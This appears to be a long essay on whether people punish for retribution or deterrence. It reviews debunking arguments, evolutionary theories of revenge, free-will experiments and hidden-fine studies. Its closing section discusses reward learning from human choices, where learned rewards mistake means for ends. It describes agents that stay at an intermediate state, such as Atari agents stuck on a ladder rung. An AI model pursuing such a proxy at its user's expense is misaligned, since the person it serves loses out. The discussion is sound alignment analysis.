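Debunking arguments take away the support for a belief, such as the belief that a thief deserves to suffer. Merely wanting him to suffer needs no such support, because a desire makes no claim that could be false. Similarly, people don't lose their appetite, or think they ought to, when they learn that hunger evolved because animals that ate left more descendants.

Whether the argument affects the woman's motive therefore depends on what she wants. If she wants the thief to suffer whether or not he deserves it, she can accept every step of the argument and still pay for the fine, though she may have to stop calling it justice.

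If she wants retribution in the strict sense, she wants to punish him because he deserves it, and this motive does include a belief. If Greene convinces her that she has no reason to think thieves deserve to suffer, she may lose interest in the fine. But she still wants justice done and has only stopped believing that a fine would achieve it, just as Bernard Williams's man who wants gin still wants it after learning that his glass contains petrol.

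Greene reports a partial change of this kind in himself. He writes that understanding the roots of his retributive impulses makes him less likely to give them moral authority. He doesn't claim that the impulses have gone away.

### Does a basic norm need support?

The philosopher Shaun Nichols defends retribution without claiming that it rests on any deeper principle. He presented this view in *Brute Retributivism* (2013) and returned to the subject in his book *Bound* (2015). According to May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Bound*, Nichols thinks that the retributive norm is widespread, grounded in anger, and "inferentially basic", meaning that people don't derive it from anything else. He also argues that we can't require moral beliefs to come from a process free of emotion.

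Nichols himself uses a debunking argument against the common belief that human choices have no prior causes. People look inward, find no causes for their decisions, and infer that there are none. But introspection is a poor guide to the causes of decisions, so the belief is unjustified. People who think that wrongdoers deserve punishment have made no such inference, so their belief can't be debunked in this way. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nichols counts retributive attitudes among the cases in which an intuition needs no further justification.

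This is a good description of what a terminal value would look like from the inside, but as a defence of the norm it would cover too many other norms as well. Greene compares his retributive impulses to any hang-ups he may have about unusual but harmless sexual behaviour. Many societies have condemned such behaviour, often out of disgust and without seeing a need for a further reason. If being widespread, basic and emotional were enough, their norm would have been defensible too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* objects to Nichols that retributive justice needs a grounding in other deep moral principles. A retributivist who accepts this might appeal to the equal worth of persons, as Dahan Katz does, and a debunker would then have to explain away that belief as well.

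### Love of one's children

If natural selection explains away retribution, it seems to explain away parental love too. Greene raises this problem himself, asking whether a parent should feel uneasy about loving her own children more than others once she learns that she does so because they share her genes. Someone who refused to act on any tendency with an amoral evolutionary cause, he writes, would be "ultimately unwilling to be human". He leaves open which of these tendencies we should reject.

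Wanting one's child to do well involves no claim that could be false, so love in this sense is as safe from an explanation of its origin as hunger is. The belief at risk is that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, for example that a father should pull his son from a river before a stranger's son. Greene's steps apply unchanged to this belief. It comes from feelings that spread because parents who had them left more descendants, and the feelings would have spread whether or not parents have this duty.

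Wiegman's version seems to apply too, since the father's duty to his son isn't supposed to depend on which rescue does more good. Wiegman accepts that his argument may extend beyond punishment, but he wants to argue for one emotion and one principle at a time. The duty could still be justified indirectly, because children do better when a particular person is responsible for them. But then the father's reason to favour his son is the same sort of reason a court has for punishing thieves to make the streets safer.

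Wiegman most wants to spare the belief that pain is bad. He argues that deterrence is by definition different from value apart from consequences, while biological goods such as survival may be part of what makes a life go well. So his argument against retribution doesn't carry over to pain. A broader argument might still undermine that belief. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, raises this problem for Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who use evolution to cast doubt on favouring oneself and one's family but not on universal benevolence. Kahane replies that if their argument works, we must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, and that if this conviction can be defended, their argument against partiality fails.

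Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a broader argument against realism, the view that some things are valuable independently of what anyone thinks or feels. A realist might say that natural selection had nothing to do with truths about value, but Street argues that our values would then match those truths only by luck. Or the realist might say that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better: certain attitudes helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.

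Street gives up realism but keeps the values, holding that what is valuable depends on what people value. Kahane also points out that debunking arguments assume there is an objective truth that our feelings could get wrong. Without that assumption, the father and the woman who punishes thieves can only ask whether their attitudes fit with everything else they care about. This is the test of reflective endorsement again, with the origin of the attitude as one more fact to consider. The test probably also explains why most people would keep parental love but hesitate over revenge. The two have much the same kind of history, but people approve of parental love more.

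### Deterrence or repair

All of this assumes that retributive feelings evolved because they deterred cheats. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak give the most detailed case for this explanation in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013). They use the welfare trade-off ratio, which measures how much weight one person gives to another's welfare. A man with a ratio of 1:2 towards his neighbour will take a gain of one unit even if she loses up to two. Someone who makes her lose ten units to gain one evidently cares very little about her welfare.

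On this theory, revenge evolved to make such people raise the ratio, out of caution rather than affection. The theory explains why people resent deliberate harm more than accidents, since an accident shows nothing about how much the other person cares about them. Revenge also endangers useful relationships, so McCullough and colleagues propose that a second system, forgiveness, evolved to restrain it when the relationship is worth saving. *To punish or repair?* (Petersen, Sell and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern in views about criminals. How strongly people want to react depends on the seriousness of the crime, while whether they prefer punishment or repair depends on the criminal's apparent value as a future associate.

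A rival theory holds that retributive feelings evolved to restore a fair balance of benefits between the offender and the victim. The offender should first make good the loss and then pay something extra, which discourages a repetition. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) tested this in four experiments with 74 Mentawai adults, who grow crops in Indonesia and have no centralized political authority, and 600 adults in the United States. There were four main findings:

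- Participants wanted victims to receive compensation in the same currency as their loss.
- They wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more.
- They wanted offenders to pay a penalty on top of restitution.
- They wanted a larger penalty for repeat offenders and for deliberate offences.

The result about currency is the most useful for choosing between the theories. A thief who has to give up a pig loses just as much whether the victim gets the pig or nobody does, so deterrence alone gives no reason to care how the victim is repaid. The result about the victim's suffering is less decisive, because a man who does more damage for the same gain has shown less regard for his victim, and McCullough and colleagues would also expect people to punish him more. The larger penalties for repeated and deliberate offences fit both theories, as the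 researchers intended, since their own theory includes deterrence.

The choice of theory matters a good deal to Greene's version of the debunking argument, which relies on the cause of the belief being morally irrelevant. If the feelings respond to how much an offender took and what would make things fair again, a retributivist can say that they respond to something like desert. Even so, those feelings would support the belief that thieves owe compensation better than the belief that thieves should suffer, since a thief could give back the pig plus another one and suffer very little.

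Wiegman's version depends less on which effect of punishment made the intuition spread, because deterrence and restored cooperation are both consequences. But it does assume that the intuition spread because of its consequences. If a person came to believe in desert by reasoning from the equal worth of persons, her belief would have a different origin, and Wiegman would have to show that her reasoning only rationalized her anger.

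Wilson (2021), in *Retribution as Ancient Artifact and Modern Malady*, draws a more practical conclusion from the evolutionary history. She compares moral outrage to the rush of adrenaline that helped our ancestors escape from lions and now makes it harder to give a speech. She argues that outrage once kept growing groups together but now sustains prison policies that don't reduce crime. Like Kelly's case against the language of blame, this is an objection to the effects of retribution, not to retribution as an end.

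### Telling people that free will is an illusion

Most of the relevant experiments test whether people punish less when they doubt that anyone has free will. This is slightly different from testing whether people would punish less if they learned where their motive to punish came from.

Some philosophers think they should. Caruso, in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, argues that the urge to strike back makes people want to believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Caruso also argues that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve it. Vilhauer, in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminals as Ends in Themselves*, argues that doubt about free will is enough to reject desert as a justification for punishment. Punishment can cause profound suffering, so anyone who justifies it by desert should be able to show beyond reasonable doubt that the offender acted freely, and Vilhauer thinks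 nobody can.

Nichols predicts that such arguments will make little difference to how much people blame one another. People sometimes soften towards a murderer when they hear about his terrible childhood, but Nichols thinks this happens because a vivid picture of the murderer as a victim distracts them from their anger. An abstract belief that every choice has a prior cause would have no such effect.

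An earlier experiment gives him some support. In *Moral responsibility and determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens. When they asked in the abstract whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. Other participants read about a man in that universe who kills his wife and children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully responsible.

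Azim Shariff and colleagues, including Greene, reported the opposite in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014). In a survey, people who believed less in free will were less supportive of retributive punishment, but no less supportive of punishment for the sake of its results. The researchers then gave a few dozen students either a passage denying free will or a neutral one, and asked them to sentence a killer whom treatment had made very unlikely to reoffend. Those who read the passage denying free will recommended about five years in prison, and the others about ten.

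Later studies mostly failed to find such an effect. In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Andrew Monroe, Garrett Brady and Bertram Malle (2017) tried several ways of weakening belief in free will and found no effect on blame, and none on punishment where they measured it. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) gave texts against free will to 87 professional judges. The judges' belief in free will fell, but the sentences they recommended didn't change. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, found that such texts and similar methods did reduce belief in free will. After correcting for small samples and selective publication, it found no good evidence that this changed anything else about how people thought or behaved.

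The early finding is therefore probably wrong, or at least much too large. But the later ones don't show that people would go on punishing if they really gave up belief in free will. The texts lowered that belief by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average. If each standard deviation of belief raises punishment by 0.2 standard deviations, the texts would reduce punishment by about 0.06 standard deviations, and an experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that.

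Monroe and colleagues did find a strong effect when they changed what participants believed about the particular offender. People blamed him less if he seemed less able to choose what he did. So blame seems to depend on a belief about whether this man could choose on this occasion, which a general lecture on free will may not change.

### What a drop in punishment would show

Suppose that a better experiment did persuade people that nobody has free will, and that they then punished less. It might be tempting to conclude that they had wanted deterrence all along, since their wish for retribution gave way so easily. The opposite conclusion would be closer to the truth. Fines can discourage thieves whether or not thieves have free will, so a person who wants only deterrence has no reason to stop. The table compares this case with the hidden fines in Zurich:

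| What the punisher wants | If she comes to believe that nobody has free will | If she knows that nobody will ever learn of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer thefts | Carries on | Stops |
| The thief to get what he deserves | Stops, if she thinks desert requires free will | Carries on |
| The thief to suffer, deserved or not | Carries on | Carries on |

A drop would show that the motive had depended on a belief about free will, most likely the belief that free choice makes people deserve what they get. We would expect such a drop in someone who wants justice for its own sake and has changed her mind about what justice requires.

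If punishment did not decrease, it would be harder to say why. She might want only deterrence, or want the thief to suffer regardless of what he deserves. Or she might agree with the many philosophers who think a person can deserve punishment even if earlier events determined everything he did.

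## Whether experiments on punishment really remove the payoff

The best evidence that anyone wants retribution comes from experiments in which researchers took away the benefit of punishing and people punished anyway. But researchers may remove one benefit and leave another. They may also fail to convince participants that the benefit is gone, or use a procedure that works on average but not for everyone. Some participants could then still be punishing for a benefit when they appear not to be.

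### Telling the offender why

In many revenge stories, the avenger makes sure that the villain learns who is killing him and why. The philosopher Peter French thinks this is essential. If the target doesn't know the reason, he writes, "the act of revenge has misfired". Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested whether ordinary punishers agree.

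They preregistered their main experiment, putting their plans on record before it began. They recruited 1,959 people in the United States and matched most of them in pairs. One member of each pair divided 50 tedious computer tasks between them, and both earned $1.50 however he divided the work. The rules forced him to leave his partner with either 40 tasks or 45. She didn't know this, so she thought he had chosen to be unfair. She then learned that each of them would get a surprise $1 bonus and that she could take 50 or 90 cents of his at no cost to herself.

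If she took 90 cents, he would never know that he had lost anything. If she took 50 cents, what he learned depended on which group she was in. The researchers analysed the choices of 805 people:

| What he learned if she took 50 cents | Took nothing | Took 50 cents | Took 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| He had lost 50 cents | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| He had lost it for being unfair | 34% | 41% | 25% |
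| He had lost it for being unfair, and his partner had decided this | 32% | 34% | 34% |

People were twice as likely to take 50 cents when he would learn the reason as when he would learn nothing. Most of the difference came from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents, so they gave up some of the punishment to explain it. Telling him only about the loss made no significant difference.

When asked how he would feel, people expected him to feel about equally bad whether or not he learned the reason, so they don't seem to have thought an explanation would hurt him more. Some did hope to improve him, since those who thought the 50-cent fine would make him treat others better were more likely to choose it. But allowing for this reduced the effect of the explanation by only about 17%. The true figure could be higher, because a single rating given after the decision is a crude measure of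 what someone hoped to achieve.

Molnar and colleagues conclude that there is very little evidence of a purely retributive motive, by which they mean a wish to make the offender suffer. Someone who doesn't know about a loss doesn't suffer from it. But a person can want an offender to get what he deserves without caring how he feels about it. Even when the offender wouldn't find out about the loss, 63% of people took money from him, and most of those took the larger sum. The researchers attribute this to a concern for fair shares. They may be right, but without a comparison group in which a computer divided the work, they can't rule out that people thought he deserved to lose the money.

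In one-shot games such as Fehr and Gächter's, the offender learned about the fine and could easily guess the reason, so punishers could still have been trying to send a message. The fines in Zurich were hidden from offenders, so a wish to send a message can't explain them.

### Being pleased that punishment worked

Friederike Funk, Victoria McGeer and Mario Gollwitzer (2014) report in *Get the Message* that punishers were more satisfied when the offender responded to the punishment than when they heard nothing from him. A response showing that he had changed for the better also satisfied them more than one showing that he had not. If people wanted only to give offenders what they deserve, it is hard to see why the response would matter.

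But people can be pleased by a result they weren't aiming for. Someone who fined a cheat because the cheat deserved it may still be glad to hear that he has reformed, and so may someone who never fined him. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* points out that, in this line of research, people who punished and people who did not were about equally satisfied that justice had been done. It therefore tests whether expecting to hear about punishment's effect changes how much people punish.

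Players in groups of four each received €4 and could put any part of it into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Each player could then pay to reduce another's earnings by four times the amount paid. Some groups knew they would later learn whether the others regretted their contributions and what they would contribute in future, while the other groups knew they would not. Among the 203 players who understood the game, this made no detectable difference to spending on punishment (*p* = .595).

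The result is weak evidence, partly because there was little to punish. Players contributed almost three quarters of their money on average, and 69% punished nobody. In addition, 28 people in the groups without the information later answered incorrectly when asked whether they had received it. The researchers suspect that the question was confusing, but they can't rule out that some players expected the information when they chose their fines.

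Another problem is that the study varied only whether punishers would hear the result. The fined player lost the money in both kinds of group, and the fine could change his behaviour equally well in both. Someone who wants free riders to contribute more has the same reason to fine them whether or not she will hear the result, just as someone who helps a sick stranger for the stranger's sake would help without expecting to hear whether he recovered. The study is therefore some evidence that people don't punish for the pleasure of hearing that the fine worked, but hardly any evidence about whether they punish to get free riders to contribute more.

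### Is the message a means or an end?

Suppose a woman wants a thief to know what his fine is for. If she wants this because she thinks he will then steal less, the message is a means, and researchers should add it to the list of payoffs to remove. She may also want him to understand for its own sake. Molnar and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that people value sharing an understanding of the situation with the offender. The stories fit it too, since an explanation can't reform a villain who is about to die.

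Alternatively, the offender's understanding may be part of getting his due, as keeping quiet at night is part of being civil. The punisher's wish to explain would then be a realizer desire. A retributivist who thinks a punishment is incomplete if it goes unnoticed will spend less on hidden fines than on open ones, even if she cares nothing for deterrence. The gap between open and hidden fines in Zurich would then overstate how much the men wanted to deter.

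If the fine is only a way to send a message, people should stop fining when they can send the message by itself. In an earlier study by Molnar and colleagues, 194 people imagined that a partner had left them 85% of the work. They could take any part of his one-dollar bonus and send him one of four messages or none. Most people (87%) took some of the money, and 63% of those also told him why. Only three people explained their displeasure and left his bonus alone. Among those who took the whole dollar, 23% sent no message, and one wrote that the partner "does not deserve an explanation".

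No real money was at stake in that study, but Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser (2005) did find that people punish less when they can express their emotions to the other player. People seem to want both to impose a loss and to express their feelings, and to accept less of one for more of the other.

The same question arises about an offender's remorse. The retributivist Michael Moore argued that people widely share the judgement that deserved suffering is enough for justice. Bauer and Poama (2020) tested this in *Does suffering suffice?* on about 900 people, using a description of a rape case and general questions about punishment. They treated the offender's willingness to make up for his crime as an alternative to suffering. Their results went against the claim that retributive judgements are widespread and were mixed on whether suffering is enough. Even if people want remorse, they may want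 it for its own sake, and an offender who repents only because he fears prison might not satisfy them.

### Doubting what the researcher says

Bauer and Poama also asked whether criminals deserve to suffer "even if their suffering will not produce any positive benefits". To answer this as worded, people must be able to set aside their ordinary beliefs about prison and crime. Participants who read about Julie and Mark often couldn't set aside their beliefs about incest, and kept expecting harm that the story had ruled out.

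People can keep some doubt even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) taught 74 students to press pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists. They then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks. Afterwards the students rated, from 0 to 100, how sure they had been that the warning signal for that wrist no longer meant a shock. The two groups averaged 83 and 86.

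An average of 85 could mean everyone was fairly sure, or that about one person in seven was certain nothing had changed. The spread of the students' answers suggests something in between. The difference matters a good deal in a punishment experiment, because a few people who think the offender will find out could produce hidden fines by themselves.

Such people could account for the fines in Zurich only if most of the men there doubted what the researchers told them, which seems unlikely. The men passed a quiz on the rules, which shows that they understood what they were told but not that they believed it. Suppose that those who believed it wanted only deterrence and so imposed no hidden fines, while those who doubted it fined unfair trustees just as they did in the open games. The effect of unfairness in the hidden games, as a fraction of its effect in the open games, should then roughly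 equal the share of doubters. For the amount that victims spent, that fraction was about three quarters, though effect sizes are only a rough guide to sums of money.

When punishment is cheap, it is harder to rule out that people punish because they all see a small chance that the trustee will find out. A man who puts that chance at 10% should still spend 10 centimes on a fine if deterring the trustee is worth more than a franc to him. In the experiment by Molnar and colleagues, punishment cost nothing, so any such chance could have been reason enough to punish.

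### Strangers who might come back

People may also accept that a game will be played only once and still react as though it were the start of a longer relationship. In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) studied people who punish someone for mistreating a stranger. One anonymous player, the dictator, divided $10 between himself and a recipient. A punisher could spend up to $5 of her own money to reduce what he kept.

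The dictators also made a series of choices between money for themselves and money for the recipient, and another series between money for themselves and money for the punisher. The punishers earned 25 cents for each of these choices they guessed correctly. Dictators who gave less to the recipient also placed less value on the punisher (*r* = .43), and the punishers assumed this. Their guesses about how the dictator would treat them were indistinguishable from their guesses about how he would treat the recipient. The worse they expected him to treat them, the more they punished him.

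In a second experiment, run online, dictators gave each person either 10 or 50 cents out of a dollar. Punishers who knew only how the dictator had treated someone else punished him more if he had given that person 10 cents. Punishers who also knew how he had treated them punished according to their own treatment. The effect of how he had treated the other person was about a seventh as large and not statistically significant.

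Krasnow and colleagues attribute this to humans having evolved in small groups, where someone who mistreated your neighbour might well mistreat you next. They argue that punishment evolved to protect the punisher, and that anonymity and being told they won't meet the wrongdoer again don't stop people from punishing. They compare it to sexual arousal, which evolved to promote reproduction but doesn't stop when a man knows a woman is using contraception.

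This explanation covers two different states of mind. A punisher may suspect that she will meet the dictator again. She then believes that punishing him might benefit her later, so the researchers haven't removed the payoff and her motive may be instrumental. Or she may be certain that she will never meet him again and get angry anyway, because seeing mistreatment provokes anger. Deterrence would then explain why people react this way, but it wouldn't be her goal. The comparison with contraception fits this second case better, because a man who knows that a woman can't conceive may still desire her, but not as a means to having children.

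The experiments don't show which of these states of mind the punishers were in, because Krasnow and colleagues measured what the punishers expected from the dictator's choices in the game, not whether they expected to meet him again. In the first experiment, those choices could also affect the punishers' earnings. Some punishers may have been retaliating for the meanness they expected, which is closer to revenge than to deterrence.

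The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that third parties punish people because they deserve it. A dictator who is mean to a stranger presumably deserves some punishment, even if he was fair to the punisher. But once punishers knew how the dictator had treated them, his meanness to the stranger had little effect on how they punished him. Retribution may motivate victims strongly but bystanders only weakly, as the Zurich results also suggest.

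### When the reward keeps its appeal

Research on habits shows how easily researchers can wrongly think they have removed a payoff. In outcome devaluation experiments, anyone who keeps working for a reward after it has supposedly lost its value counts as acting out of habit, but they may still value the reward.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of practice then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of practice kept pressing. Later attempts to repeat the result failed. Two of the teams, one led by Eva Pool and the other by Rani Gera, found that most people kept pressing however much they had practised. Both teams concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit.

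Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned and might want it later, so being full was no reason to stop earning it. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish quickly. Others may have thought a high score was the point of the task, or pressed keys because they were bored. Eating one snack can also spoil a person's appetite for the other, and someone who has lost interest in both will press equally often for each.

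Earlier researchers had checked that people liked the snack less after eating it, but they relied mainly on averages, which can fall sharply even when some people like the snack as much as before.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to the participant's pay. After one or three days of practice, participants learned that one of the two, for example gold, would now reduce their pay. They couldn't save that reward for later or enjoy it in some other way. The researchers analysed data from 107 students, after excluding 16 who hadn't learned which signal led to which reward.

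A statistical procedure sorted the students into 71 who clearly adjusted to the change and 36 who adjusted less. But on average the 36 adjusted about as much as the people Pool's and Gera's teams had counted as responding to the change. Some of the 36 never pressed for the losing reward in the final test, and the procedure misclassified them because they had pressed so little during practice that they could hardly cut back. Extra practice didn't produce habits either, since 56% clearly adjusted after one day and 77% after three.

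The 36 also rated the losing reward higher than the others did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the announcement. Across all the students, those who saw a bigger difference in value between the two rewards changed their behaviour more (a rank correlation of .32). When the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, they likewise found that people whose liking for the snack had dropped less changed their pressing less (correlations of .20 and .28), but that how much their hunger had fallen made no difference.

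Correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained, and the researchers had not preregistered these analyses. They also had no comparison group that ate snacks, so some of the improvement may come from using money or giving explicit instructions. Still, they have shown that much apparent habit may be people pursuing a reward they still wanted.

De Wit and colleagues had already failed five times to create habits through practice. In two experiments people avoided shocks or loud noises, in another they earned coins, and in the last two they followed Tricomi's procedure with snacks. In New York, people who practised for three days pressed about 8,600 times on average, compared with 1,900 for those who practised for one day. Yet both groups cut back about equally on the snack they had eaten. In Amsterdam, people still pressed somewhat for a snack they had just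 eaten their fill of. But when the researchers told them to press only for the snack they preferred, they pressed for it about 22 times out of 27, and fewer than 3 times for the other. Confusion about what the researchers wanted may therefore explain some of the earlier pressing.

Even a well-designed procedure may confuse people. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) note in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that participants commonly misinterpret attempts to devalue a reward. They add that people may suppress a habit when they have time to think, which could explain why habits have mostly appeared in tasks that force a quick response.

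If people rarely keep working for things they no longer want, habit is a less likely explanation of the hidden fines, which helps defenders of the payoff-removal test. Habit is still possible, though, because people have had years to learn to stand up to cheats, and de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. The punishment experiments could also have failed to remove the payoff. Someone who fines a cheat in secret may have a use for the fine that the researcher hasn't thought of, just as a participant who earns snacks on a full stomach may have a use for the snacks.

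### What a sound punishment study would check

Researchers should find out what each punisher expects her fine to achieve. They could ask her how likely the offender is to learn about the fine and whether he will treat anyone better because of it, and pay her for accuracy wherever they can check the answer. Someone who has just imposed a fine may persuade herself that it will do some good, but asking beforehand may put the idea into her head, so the researchers could ask half the participants before they choose and half afterwards.

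Researchers could test whether people who are certain that a fine will achieve nothing still impose it, and compare their fines with those of people who have doubts. That comparison would be more informative than reporting that the average participant believed the instructions.

Charging participants more to impose a fine would also help, since a slight hope of deterring someone can justify paying only a little. A stricter version would make the result harmful instead of worthless, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did. For instance, each hidden fine might also take a little money from an innocent player. Anyone who still paid for the fine would probably have a strong desire for the cheat to lose money. Someone who stopped paying might want that too but care more about the innocent player, just as some of Batson's participants cared about Elaine but not enough to take painful shocks for her.

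Researchers could control for the wish to send a message by telling every cheat exactly what he did wrong, whether or not anyone fined him. A punisher would then not need to fine him to get the message across. Batson's group controlled for selfish reasons for helping in the same way.

Finally, researchers shouldn't classify people only by the difference between what they spend on open and hidden fines. That difference is zero for someone who never fines anybody, and also for a pure retributivist who spends the same large amount on both because he doesn't care what the offender knows. A similar score grouped students who never pressed for the losing reward with some who kept pressing for it. Each person would need to play enough games to show whether she regularly fines cheats, leaves innocent players alone, and keeps fining cheats when she expects no benefit. Researchers could then count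 the people who do all three, which the averages from Zurich don't allow.

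## Whether choices alone can reveal which goals are terminal

If a researcher carried out all those checks and had a complete record of what each person chose, could she tell from the choices alone who wanted punishment for its own sake? Engineers who build AI systems that learn goals from human choices face the same problem, and some have proved how much choices can reveal about a person's goals.

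### Vegetables or ice cream

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choose. Given a choice between ice cream and vegetables, she takes the vegetables. If she enjoys them more, the assistant should cook them more often. But she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

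In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each state by how good it is in itself, while a value function scores it by the total reward expected from there on. (The term "value" is confusing here, because a state can have a high value without anyone valuing it for its own sake.) Suppose ice cream gives Alice 3 units of pleasure, while vegetables take away 1 unit now but bring her 6 units of good health later. Ice cream has the higher reward, 3 against −1, but vegetables have the higher value, 5 against 3.

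Alice chooses vegetables for their overall value, which includes their later effects on her health. An assistant that took her choice as a sign of reward, meaning that she wants vegetables for their own sake, would keep serving them even after someone invented an equally healthy ice cream.

### How expectations get into the learned reward

The usual way to learn a reward function is to show people two short episodes, such as clips of a robot at work, and ask which they prefer. A program then searches for the reward function that best predicts their answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized this method in 2017, and choice data now plays an important part in training AI products (Van Roy, *Reward Learning*, 2025).

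The program assumes that people compare the total reward within each episode, but people also look ahead. Someone who watches two clips of a chess game will probably prefer the one in which her side captures the opponent's queen, although all she wants is to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore propose that people score an episode like this:

score = rewards during the episode + value of the state in which it ends

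Christiano's team had already found signs of this in their results, where the learned reward functions gave credit for rewards that people expected later.

Marklund and colleagues prove what happens when people choose by this score and the program assumes that they look only at rewards. In the simplest case, two episodes start in the same state and last one step, so that one ends in state A and the other in state B. The starting state adds the same amount to both scores. How strongly a person prefers the first episode therefore depends only on how much more value A has than B. The program puts the whole preference down to reward:

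learned reward of A − learned reward of B = value of A − value of B

With unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking every state to every other, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. Adding the same constant to every state doesn't change which behaviour scores best, so the program has learned the value function and will use it as a reward function. If the episodes are longer, it learns some mixture of the reward and value functions.

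### Stuck at the means

This mistake can do harm. Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which a program that assigns reward wherever people see promise does not follow the route that people would take.

The example has three states, which we can call the common state, the means and the end. In the version they draw, the common state has a reward of 0, the means −1 and the end 20. An agent in the common state can stay or try to move on, and an attempt succeeds one time in 15. It can stay at the means as long as it likes or move straight to the end. It always goes back to the common state from the end.

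The best policy is to keep moving. A full round takes 17 steps on average, 15 in the common state and one in each of the other two, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

We can measure a state's value by how much an agent following the right policy would gain by starting there instead of in the common state. Starting at the end brings 20 in one step, and an average step is worth 1.12, so the gain is 20 − 1.12 = 18.88. Starting at the means brings 19 over two steps, so the gain is 19 − 2.24 = 16.76. The means therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the highest value.

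Now suppose that the program learns a reward function that is 87% true reward and 13% value. The means then scores −0.87 + 2.18 = 1.31. The table compares the two policies under three reward functions:

| Reward function | Common state | Means | End | Average if the agent keeps moving | Average if it stays at the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 87% reward, 13% value | 0 | 1.31 | 19.85 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
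| Value only | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |

The best policy under the mixed reward function is to stay at the means forever. The agent collects 1.31 per step under that function, while the person it works for gets −1. The best policy changes once value makes up about 12.6% of the mixture. Even if the program had the other two rewards exactly right, the agent would stay at the means if the program gave it a reward above 1.25.

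Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, however small the share of value in the mixture, the agent in this three-state arrangement will get stuck at the means if the reward at the end is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

Something similar has happened in practice. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent went to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, it walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and only sometimes jumped up to catch him.

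### A town that wants deterrence

Marklund and colleagues don't discuss punishment, so this is only an illustration. Suppose the people of a town dislike punishing anyone and do it purely as a deterrent. Each day they have a 1 in 15 chance of catching a thief. When they catch one, they put him in the stocks for a day, which is worth −1 to them because of the trouble and discomfort. Thieves then stay away from the next day's market, which is worth 20 to the town.

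If these people compare short clips of town life, they will prefer one that ends with a thief in the stocks to one that ends with an ordinary day, because they expect a safe market to follow. A program that learns from their choices may treat having a thief in the stocks as good in itself. If it then ran the town's justice system, it would keep the first thief there permanently, so the town would bear the burden of punishing him every day and never hold the market.

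In another town, people might put thieves in the stocks because they think thieves deserve it. These people could easily choose the same clips as people in the first town, and a program given only their choices could not tell the two towns apart.

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed allowing for people's expectations by assuming that they judge each action by how good it is compared with the best one available. This works if people's beliefs are correct, but Marklund and Van Roy show how it can fail when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach some treasure, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. She will prefer clips in which it heads left. A program that knows there is a wall on the left, and assumes she knows it too, will infer that she wants the robot to go to the left edge for its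 own sake.

The same reasoning could wrongly identify people as retributivists. If the people of the first town mistakenly believed that punishing thieves in secret deterred other thieves, a program that correctly treated secret punishment as no deterrent would infer that they wanted the punishment for its own sake. A researcher who infers retribution from hidden fines makes the same mistake if the punishers didn't believe her when she told them the fines were hidden.

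### When rewarding the means does no harm

The three-state example is unusually sensitive. Its end has a high reward, but the agent can't go there often. Its means has a high value and a low reward, and the agent can stay there as long as it likes. If we make the end easier to get back to, the agent tolerates much more confusion between reward and value:

| Chance of leaving the common state | Average under the right policy | Share of value at which the agent gets stuck |
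|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.75 | 63% |
| 1 in 15 | 1.12 | 12.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.19 | 6.1% |

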